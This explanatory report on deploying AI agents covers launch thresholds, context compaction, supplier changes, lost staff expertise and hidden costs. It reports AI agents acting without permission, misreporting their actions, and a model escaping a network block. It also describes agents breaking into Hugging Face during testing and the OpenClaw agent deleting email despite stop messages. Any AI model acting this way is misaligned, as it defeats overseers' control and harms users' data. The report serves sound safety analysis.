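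OpenAI lacked both a measurement of sycophancy and a threshold for pausing the rollout. Even with a sycophancy score, someone would have had to decide what score was bad enough to outweigh users' approval. The testers' doubts were a measurement of sorts and reached the right people in time, but OpenAI had no rule for what to do when testers objected and the numbers looked good.

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI's A/B tests also count these ratings, so a model trained to get users' approval is likely to do well in them whether or not it has become more useful.

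OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measures or testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks, but it did not say how bad any of these results would have to be to block a launch.

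GPT-4o was a chat model, not an agent, but people launching an agent can face the same decision. The shop might judge its agent by customer ratings, for instance, and customers are usually pleased to get a refund they were not owed. A rollback also achieves less with an agent. Restoring the old GPT-4o stopped the flattery but could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice. If the shop goes back to its clerks, it still has to recover the money it wrongly refunded, and it can't take back an address that the agent has sent to a stranger.

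### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI already had a written threshold when it was testing a new model called Astra in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It sets some test scores in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

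On 7 August, after a few days of test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the definite rating on 1 September, after Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. If OpenAI had waited for that proof, work could have continued under the old controls for another 25 days.

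Another reason for the delay, besides the threshold, was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the threshold and the break-in as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

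It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule, which was to halt further development. It halted only the work that fell short of the new controls and continued smaller-scale work. This was enough if the new controls met the Critical standard, but OpenAI had not written that standard when it adopted the rule. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, yet on 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, the update was still only planned. OpenAI had therefore decided when to stop without deciding what would allow it to continue. It worked out those conditions while a launch was pending, and itself judged them sufficient.

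*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, had pointed to this weakness. It objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI needed to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also described the Critical level in cybersecurity as sounding extremely high, and Astra reached that level within a year and a half.

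Even so, the threshold meant that the company had to explain why it was safe to continue with Astra, whereas the GPT-4o testers had to argue for stopping and lost that argument.

In the same month, OpenAI introduced a narrower rule that comes closer to a complete threshold because it specifies the cases it covers, the time limit, who must act and what they must do. If monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Help Net Security, this applies to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model's outputs earn scores) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor.

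On 20 September a research model in training got around a network block and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule covered this run, the stop came well over an hour late. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Somebody still has to give that command, so the control removes only a technical delay.

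### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, designed to do harder tasks with less human help, in October. It shelved the new version at the end of September. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. In tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely, or misreported its own actions. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It was also less "lazy" when tasks became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the unauthorised behaviour.

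In April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive reactions to its GPT-4o update than to testers' doubts. It afterwards promised to treat deception, among other behaviours, as a possible reason to block a launch. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, it had also introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) that could block even internal use. In September 2026, the company put poor results on scope and honesty ahead of better performance on hard tasks, even though its annual developer conference was a day away.

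It is less clear that OpenAI had a threshold in the full sense. Jain spoke of a bar, but the press reports give no number for it and do not name the two evaluations. The release soon afterwards of GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, offers a hint. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that in one test it tried to get around warnings 23.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 17.4% for Astra, apparently the version already on sale. So OpenAI released a model that was much better than its predecessor, but held back one that was in some ways worse than the model it would have replaced.

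OpenAI may only require that each model be at least as safe as its predecessor. That rule is easy to apply, but it makes the standard depend on how safe the predecessor was, and a model that tries to get around nearly a quarter of warnings can pass. However, two cases are limited evidence, and OpenAI may instead hold its most capable model to a stricter standard.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Both Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the model OpenAI sells for everyday work, are rated Critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's rule always allowed work to resume once the right protections were in place, so the company has not necessarily broken it.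 But the Critical rating, which meant "halt" in 2025, now works more like a list of extra precautions.

The day after that release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. Reviewers must still use their judgement to decide whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that METR and three other outside organisations would assess the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors who stay for several releases could notice if the standard for passing these reviews changed.

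### Objections to fixed thresholds

A threshold set before launch can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary, as it will be when the people setting it know little about how the agent will behave. Nobody at the shop can show that 2% is a better limit than 1.8%. The shop derived its limit from the clerks' errors and the agent's savings, and it can revise both figures after a month, as long as the error rate is well below the limit at that point. If it sets no limit before launch, it will have to choose one later, when more people have a stake in the answer.

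This reply works much less well for rare and severe harms. OpenAI has no past error rate to use in setting a limit on cyberattacks, and its definition of Critical refers to "many" protected systems without saying how many. A badly chosen limit can also reassure people who should be worried. If the shop's error rate rises from 0.5% to 1.9% in a month but stays under the limit, a manager who looks only at the limit will do nothing, even though something has clearly changed.

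A second objection is that people learn to meet the threshold without improving the agent. The shop's threshold counts only refunds that the agent should not have paid, so a developer could meet it by making the agent refuse more requests, including valid ones. Staff could also record wrong refunds as goodwill gestures. The usual remedies are to count wrong refusals as well, to have the sampling done by someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the result, and to change the test cases regularly.

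Astra's test results show why a second, independent test is worth having. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. The two tests differed, so this is not evidence that OpenAI trained Astra to pass its own. But Astra's perfect score on a test modelled on the last incident was a poor guide to its behaviour in a different one.

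Independent testing is expensive, however, and a small company may have no independent tester to ask. Models can also behave differently when tested. OpenAI's framework lists this as a research problem and recommends assuming the worst plausible result, which someone still has to estimate.

Judgement also lets a team respond to unexpected problems that a fixed rule would miss. The GPT-4o testers noticed something that none of OpenAI's measurements had detected, and a threshold written a month earlier would probably not have covered sycophancy.

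But OpenAI had that judgement in April 2025 and launched anyway. A threshold can give judgement some force. The shop could decide, for example, that if two of its five most experienced clerks object to a new version, the launch waits until someone finds out why. A threshold can also let managers stop the agent earlier than the rule requires, but not later.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers feel that a model is slightly off, and OpenAI's account covers only the launch that went wrong. A rule that testers' doubts block a launch would have stopped this one, and it would cause little delay overall if they raise such doubts about one launch in twenty. But if they raise them about every other launch, and most of those turn out fine, the rule would hold up a lot of harmless work and managers would soon start looking for ways around it.

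## Instructions, versions and people that the deployment loses

The kitchenware shop tested its agent on 500 old requests and based its 2% limit on the clerks' error rate. Those figures apply to a particular set of instructions, model and harness, and to clerks who could take the work back. A deployment has *continuity* if it keeps what it relied on when people judged it safe. If an instruction, a version or an experienced clerk has gone by June, the February test results are for a different deployment from the one now running.

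These losses often go unnoticed. An agent that has lost a rule keeps working because nothing in its remaining text conflicts with what it is doing. A supplier can change the agent overnight without the deployer doing anything. The shop may not need the one clerk who understood warranty claims until months after she has left.

### How compaction removes an instruction

A harness counts the tokens in the agent's working text and starts compaction when they pass a set share of the context window. That share is usually 90–95%, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), although the harness for personal agents described in *SemaClaw* (2026) starts at 75%. The harness then sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the work, with a prompt to summarize progress so far. It discards the history and opens a fresh context containing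 the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every session), the summary, and an instruction to continue.

Suppose the shop's manager writes to the agent at nine in the morning, "Don't pay refunds on the blue casserole dishes until I've spoken to the supplier." The agent sets four requests aside. By three in the afternoon it has handled 130 others and its context window is full, so it continues from a summary. The summary accurately lists the finished cases, the open cases and the next order to look up, but it omits the manager's message, which was one sentence among thousands. The agent then treats the four casserole requests as ordinary open cases and pays the refunds.

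The summary contains everything the agent needs to keep working, so nothing has malfunctioned here. Salle and colleagues suggest that rules disappear first because the agent can continue without them, even though it needs them to do the work correctly.

Whether a rule survives compaction depends largely on where the deployer put it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's harness reloads the system prompt and the project's main instruction file from disk after a compaction. Rules that apply only to certain folders are lost when the conversation is summarized, and return only when the agent next touches a matching file. In SemaClaw, the compressed history also lacks the rule reminders that the harness supplies at the start of a session, so the harness has to add them again.

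### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of a lost instruction comes from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. For weeks she had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete in a small test inbox, and it had worked well. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). She wrote that the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction.

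Yue's screenshot of the conversation, as Willison describes it, shows the agent running commands to move old emails to the trash, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She ran to the computer and stopped the agent by killing its processes.

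The screenshot is evidence of the commands and the ignored messages, but the compaction, the lost instruction and the weeks of trouble-free use rest only on Yue's account. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* reports that the outlet could not verify what happened to the inbox. Accounts of the damage also differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

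Yue's explanation is plausible but incomplete. She told a questioner that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but had not determined whether she had missed one. TechCrunch suggests that the agent may have reverted to its instructions from the test inbox. If Yue had usually approved the agent's suggestions there, a summary of the work so far could have included the deletions but omitted the step where she gave permission.

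Compaction doesn't explain why the stop commands failed. Yue sent them once the agent was already deleting, so they were the newest text in the conversation and the least likely to have been lost in a summary. The harness may have held her messages until a run of commands had finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. The first fault would require a repair to the harness, and the second a stop control that doesn't depend on the model, which is in effect what Yue used when she reached the computer.

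Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. If her explanation is right, more weeks of testing on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem, because that inbox never filled the context window. The shop's limited trial could miss the same problem, since at 100 requests a day the agent might finish before its first compaction, while at 2,000 it would go through many.

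When Yue confronted the agent, it replied that it had written her rule into memory and that "It won't happen again." The apology is no safeguard, and the memory entry helps only if the harness returns it to the model's context after each compaction. OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), it gives the model one turn before each compaction to save durable notes there, but skips this turn if the agent's workspace is read-only. An instruction that the model doesn't save then stays in context only if the compaction summary includes it.

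### How often rules survive

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on Yue's story. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the text passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the researchers sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards.

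The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent broke the instruction by deleting data in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped it (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages, so they are not fully independent, but the difference is large.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern in a wider test. Seven models received a company rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the firm, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still in view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. For five of the models, Chen also compared violation rates by whether the summary kept the rule, and found 0% when it did and 38% when it did not.

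In both experiments, the agent usually behaved well even without the rule, so the loss is hard to notice. If an agent does nothing forbidden for a month, its deployer may conclude that it still has its rules, when it may have lost them and not yet met a case where they mattered.

The studies differ widely on how many rules survive compaction. Wang and colleagues tested several compaction methods, mostly with small or open models, and found that the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the inserted rules. Salle and colleagues looked at 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' instructions survived the next compaction, or about 75% when a different model judged the results. Much of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Wang and colleagues usually placed a rule once, at the very start of 100,000 tokens of often unrelated text, while real users give instructions about the task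 at hand. Wang and colleagues also used weaker models. When they tested 126 instructions that people had written in reports of software problems, the best method kept 28.6%.

For a deployer, which instructions are lost matters more than the 81% average. In the real sessions, compaction dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how the agent should work and 37% of those about what it should leave alone. Wang and colleagues also found that rules about how to work survived least often. Chen compared rules specific to one organisation with general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisation's rules and by 6 points for the general norms, which models tend to follow from training even when nobody states them. The shop's agent would therefore probably still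 refuse to give out a stranger's address, but it might well lose the instruction about the casserole dishes.

Repeated compactions lose more rules, because each new summary is based on the last one and nothing restores a missing rule. Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary lacked about one rule and the tenth lacked about two, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

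The same agents' task scores barely fell. For two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, early and frequent compaction made no measurable difference to performance compared with late and rare compaction. After compaction, an agent can still check its progress by rereading its files, but it has no way to reread a rule given only in the conversation. A deployer who watches completed tasks will therefore see nothing wrong. Salle and colleagues did not find that losing the rules caused cheating, which in their runs began before the first compaction.

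These figures will go out of date, and they depend on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, dropped 2.7. In Chen's test, two of the seven models broke almost no rules after compaction. Chen also forced the summaries to be very short, and violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit rose from 15 words to 300. Newer models will probably write better summaries, and bigger windows fill up less often. But people also give better agents longer jobs, and a job that runs for days can fill any window.

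### Keeping rules out of the summary

The remedy with the least overhead is to stop relying on the summary to preserve the rules. Chen had the harness store them separately and restore them word for word after each compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. In a further test with three models, the agents still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed. Putting a rule in the system prompt worked equally well in Chen's comparison, because the harness preserves that text anyway. The same rule often disappeared when it was in a user's message or a memory entry.

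This works for rules that somebody has recognised as rules. The manager made the remark about casserole dishes in the middle of the day, and no one would have thought to add it to the system prompt. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message, pick out standing instructions and keep them in a list outside the summary. The model captured over 90% of the rules in each of their three scenarios. A deployer could do without the extra model by giving staff one place to enter temporary instructions and telling them that anything typed into the chat may be lost before the day ends.

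An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated Yue's instruction straight after compaction, unauthorised deletions still occurred in 13 sessions, down from 30. In the example session they describe, the summary had already changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. The instruction's wording may also have contributed, since a model told not to act "until I tell you to" could take the next message, "continue", as permission. For irreversible actions, deployers need limits that hold regardless of the text the model receives.

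### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

An agent can also lose its record when the supplier changes the software. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
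|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten long waits | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Older reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful and repeated itself |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April | One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance |

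These changes were to the harness and its instructions, not to the model itself. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API noticed no change, and a deployer who had recorded only the model's name and version would have had no sign of one. For continuity, the version record therefore has to include everything the supplier can alter.

Clearing old reasoning is an example of how a small change can do this. Claude Code's harness normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic also stores recently processed text so that the next request costs less, but drops it after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after more than an hour, the system would have to process the whole session again, so Anthropic decided to clear the old reasoning once at that point to save time and money.

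The bug left the instruction to clear reasoning on until the session ended, so every later request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. The agent kept making changes with less and less record of why it had started them. Each request also had to process more text afresh, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

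The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated testing, and staff who used the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests cover. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, the reviewer found the bug running on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but missed it running on Opus 4.6.

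Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March and reversed the first change about five weeks after making it. It made the last correction on 20 April, nearly seven weeks after the first change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some users felt "gaslit" by an initial response implying that nothing was wrong. Anthropic says the delay arose because each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. That is believable, since some users always complain, but it also means that the company could not settle the question with its own measurements for over a month.

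A drop of three points is hard to detect in a small test. Suppose the shop's agent handles 90% of cases perfectly and an update lowers this to 87%. If the shop runs 500 cases on each version, chance alone quite often produces a difference of about two points, so a three-point drop is weak evidence that the update made the agent worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level, the shop would need roughly 1,800 cases for each version. It could use fewer by running the same cases on both versions and analyzing only those where the results differ.

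One user, Stella Laurenzo, found a pattern without waiting for Anthropic. She analysed 6,852 of her session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from investigating first to editing first. InfoQ cautions that the postmortem does not confirm everything in her report, though the symptoms she reported fit the three causes. Her method suits deployers because it doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of the output. If the shop's agent used to consult the returns policy before 95% of refunds and now does so before 70%, something has changed, even if the shop didn't change it.

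Anthropic has promised to have more staff use the public version, test every change to the standing instructions more broadly, and introduce risky changes gradually. These measures should shorten the next such episode for its customers, but they won't help a deployer whose work differs from anything in Anthropic's tests. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that automated work is the most exposed. In an automated chain of tasks, no programmer is at the keyboard to notice and correct a worse answer, so nobody sees the fault until it turns up several steps later.

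### Losing the model altogether

A deployer can ask for notice of changes or decline some updates, but it cannot make a supplier keep selling. Suppliers retire models, suspend them, drop customers and go out of business. Deployers that have considered this risk have usually only named a second model in a document, so they don't yet have a working fallback.

The second model will not behave like the first, even with the same instructions. Anthropic spent weeks adjusting Claude Code before it released Opus 4.7 because each of its models behaves a little differently. The instruction that caused the 3% drop was part of that adjustment. A deployer that changes models in an emergency has to do the same work in an afternoon. Compaction may also work differently. When Salle and colleagues had a smaller Anthropic model write the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before on a research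 task, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Chen found that whether an agent broke a rule depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Results for one combination of models are therefore weak evidence about another.

To test its fallback, the shop would first run the second model through the 500 old requests, with the same tools and a dummy payment account, and hold it to the same 2% limit. It would then send the second model a small share of live requests every month, which would also show whether the contract, passwords and spending limits still work. It would rehearse the switch too, because at any moment some refunds are half finished. If the first agent has paid a refund but not yet closed the case, the second must be able to see the payment in the shop's own records, or the customer gets the money twice. The shop would also time the switch,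 because it can't take three days if the shop promises refunds within one.

Many deployers fall back on people when the agent is off, and how well this works depends on how many staff remain. If a shop gets 2,000 requests a day and each clerk can handle 100, it needs 20 clerks. If it has kept six, 1,400 requests go unanswered every day that the agent is off. The shop can limit the harm by ranking requests in advance, so that the six clerks take the urgent ones and customers with simple returns get a message about the delay.

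### People who knew the work

The shop could also hire new clerks, but they would lack what the old ones had learned. A clerk may know that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, or that a certain customer's angry letters are always justified. Nobody wrote this down because the people who needed it already knew it, so it never reached the agent's instructions. Once those people leave, the shop also can't tell when the agent gets such cases wrong.

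Ford is the clearest example of this, although the case should be interpreted with care. In June 2026 Ford disclosed that its AI tools for quality control had disappointed, and that it had recruited or promoted 350 experienced engineers over three years, according to International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. The engineers helped find defects and investigate problems. Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* adds that much of their experience was undocumented, so it was missing from the tools' training data.

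Ford has not said that it dismissed all 350 engineers because of AI, although some reports, including EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands*, describe it as re-employing engineers it had replaced with AI. The group included people who had worked for Ford's suppliers and staff Ford promoted. The hiring began around 2023, so it probably concerned older kinds of AI more than LLM agents. Ford's case does show that a company can have a great deal of data about its work and still lack what its experienced people know.

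Two customer-service cases are closer to the shop's. EMARKETER reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed customer-service job cuts after finding that its AI systems were "unable to cope". The Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting human representatives again in 2025, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs. Klarna still uses automated systems for routine enquiries and sends complicated ones to human representatives.

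Both companies appear to have reversed course because their AI systems did not do the job well enough, not because they had forgotten how to do the work. But a company that restores a role can get back what it lost only if the former employees are willing to return, and Klarna's new recruits had to learn the work from somebody. An employer that discovers its mistake after six weeks can probably call the same people back, but after two years most of them will have other jobs.

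The most widely quoted evidence that such reversals are common is a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, which Fortune (2026) dates to April 2026. International Business Times UK reports that 32% of 2,000 US hiring managers said their organisation had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of AI or automation, then later rehired for the same role. Their reasons for rehiring included institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace (40%), a greater need for human oversight than expected (38%), and smaller productivity gains than hoped (35%).

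Reports of the survey differ on what the 32% is a percentage of. Dawn Fay of Robert Half told the television station WPXI that it was 32% of the managers who had eliminated positions. If it refers to all 2,000 managers, 640 had rehired and 256 of them, or 13% of the whole sample, cited institutional knowledge. If it refers only to those who had cut positions, and half of the managers had, the 13% falls to about 6%. TechSpot gives the share as 29%, and Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* says "3 in 10 employers", which would be a different measure, since one large employer has many hiring managers.

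Whichever base is right, the survey records what managers remember and how they explain it. A manager who regrets a cut may find it easier to say that the lost employee had irreplaceable knowledge than that the plan was poor. Some employers also blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons, as Quartz (2026) notes, and rehiring after such a cut is not evidence about AI. Robert Half is paid to find staff for employers, so it has an interest in the result.

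Other surveys had broadly similar results. In a Careerminds survey, 32.9% of human-resources professionals said they had lost critical skills after AI-driven layoffs, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds*. In Canada, 36% of the managers who explained why they had restored roles mentioned institutional knowledge, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Both surveys share many of the US survey's weaknesses. In a Gartner survey of 321 customer-service leaders, cited by TechSpot, only 20% had reduced staff while adopting AI. Many deployers may therefore never have lost the people, and the rehiring figures are weak evidence of how often agent deployments fail because those people are gone.

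Rehiring isn't always a sign of failure. A company that cuts 100 jobs and restores ten may have been right about the other 90, and it could not have known in advance which ten it needed. But the people whose absence matters most may not have been doing much visible work. If a clerk handled only the eight strangest cases a week, a company that ranked clerks by the number of cases they handled would cut her first.

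### Signs of each loss, and tests that reveal it

When an agent has lost part of its record, it may repeat a step it has completed, ask for something it was told, or do something it declined to do earlier the same day. The shop's log should mark each compaction so that someone can compare the agent's actions before and after. Software can also check each new summary against the list of standing rules and pause the agent if a rule is missing.

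The shop can test for this failure before launch with a copy of the agent and a dummy payment account. A tester gives the agent a rule in the ordinary chat, such as the one about casserole dishes, sends it harmless requests until it has gone through several compactions, and then requests a casserole refund. The test needs many runs, because even 60 clean ones only rule out a violation rate above about 5%. In some runs, the tester should also order the agent to stop partway through a series of commands, using the phone or screen that staff would use at night, and time how long the commands continue.

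A changed version shows in the agent's habits, often before anyone can prove that its work is worse. The shop can track how many tool calls the agent makes per case, how often it opens the returns policy, and how much text it uses. If any of these jumps on a day when the shop changed nothing, the shop has reason to ask the supplier what it changed. Several similar complaints from staff are also a reason to ask, even if each one sounds like a matter of taste.

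To test for this, the shop reruns a fixed set of old cases every week and after every announced update, recording the model, harness and instructions each time. The set should include unusual conditions as well as difficult customers. A tester might have found the Claude Code bug by leaving a session idle for over an hour and then resuming it for several turns, provided that the tester used the same version and settings as the customers.

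The early signs that a deployment is losing staff expertise are questions that only one employee can answer and unusual cases that wait until she is back from holiday. Another is that the remaining clerks take longer to decide a case without the agent's draft. The shop can measure the loss by switching the agent off for an afternoon and having the clerks do the work, including a few difficult old cases whose correct outcomes are on file. It should do this before it lets anyone go, and ask those leaving which cases the others got wrong.

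## Costs left out of the account

An *ignored cost* is one that a deployment causes but its business case omits. The kitchenware shop's manager showed the finance director a plan that listed little besides the wages the shop would save. It left out the cost of switching the agent off for an afternoon and the cost of having somebody recheck 100 refunds a day.

Such costs can change the decision. The shop expected to save £900 a day in wages. But its clerks now spend ten hours a day checking the 300 refunds above £50, and a colleague spends over three hours on the random sample. At £15 an hour, the checking costs £200 a day. If the model and its harness cost 10p per request, that takes another £200 and leaves a real saving of £500. A wrong refund costs £30, so about 17 extra ones a day cancel the saving, rather than the 30 the shop had calculated. The agent stops paying for itself at an error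 rate of about 1.8%. Since the limit is 2%, the shop could lose money for months without reaching it.

Business cases omit benefits too. For instance, some customers may buy again because the agent pays refunds at three in the morning. But people who propose a project usually look harder for benefits than for costs.

### Who bears the costs

Running costs appear on the supplier's invoice but are hard to predict. The harness resends the whole text at every step, so long runs are disproportionately expensive. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 20 steps processes 210,000 tokens, while a run of 40 steps processes 820,000, nearly four times as many. Discounts for recently processed text reduce the difference. An agent stuck in a loop runs longest and delivers nothing, so a budget based on a smooth demonstration will probably be too low.

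Some companies have found these bills large enough to act on. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that operating costs are limiting AI use at several companies, although most organisations plan to invest more. Gergely's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* lists Uber, Stripe and AT&T among the companies that have made large savings by dropping proprietary models and routing requests more cleverly. Their earlier bills were evidently higher than necessary, but may still have been within budget.

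A company can also raise its own bill by rewarding employees for using more tokens. Tech Trenches' *Green All the Way Down*, a critical blog post, claims that Meta counts employees' token use in performance reviews. If so, an engineer who solves a problem with few tokens may look worse than one who leaves an agent running all night.

Review and repair often go unrecorded because the people who do them already draw a salary. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled, but the firm received no invoice for the extra reading. Repairs may also fall to another department. If the shop's bookkeeper spends an hour in April tracing a refund that the agent misdirected in March, the customer-service budget still shows a saving.

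When an agent fails, some of the harm falls on customers. Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, according to Tech Trenches, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to send password reset links to addresses they controlled. In its breach notice, Meta blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check those addresses against the ones on the accounts. The model itself may therefore have worked as intended, but the owners still lost their accounts. Tech Trenches also claims that Meta tracked how quickly the bot resolved requests, and by that measure each takeover would have looked like a success.

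Finally, some costs fall on people who neither work for the deployer nor buy anything from it. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

### The cost per accepted result

A deployer can combine the costs it bears itself into one figure:

cost per accepted result = (*a* + *r*) / *s* + *q* × *f*

Suppose a company uses an agent to make small changes to its software. Each attempt costs *a* to run and *r* to review, whether or not the reviewer accepts it. If reviewers accept a share *s* of attempts, each accepted change takes 1/*s* attempts on average. A share *q* of the accepted changes later fail, and each failure costs *f* to repair.

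Suppose a run costs $2, a review costs $10, reviewers accept 70% of attempts, 3% of accepted changes fail later, and a repair costs $400. Running and reviewing attempts then costs $12 divided by 0.7, or about $17, per accepted change. Expected repairs add 3% of $400, or $12, for a total of about $29. Less than $3 of this is for the model, about $14 is for review, and $12 is for repair. A business case that included only the supplier's invoice would miss nine-tenths of the cost.

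The company might notice that review is the largest item and remove it. It would then accept every change, at $2 each. But of every 100 changes, a reviewer would have rejected 30, and about two of the other 70 would fail as before. If each of these 32 failures costs $400 to repair, the cost per change rises to about $130.

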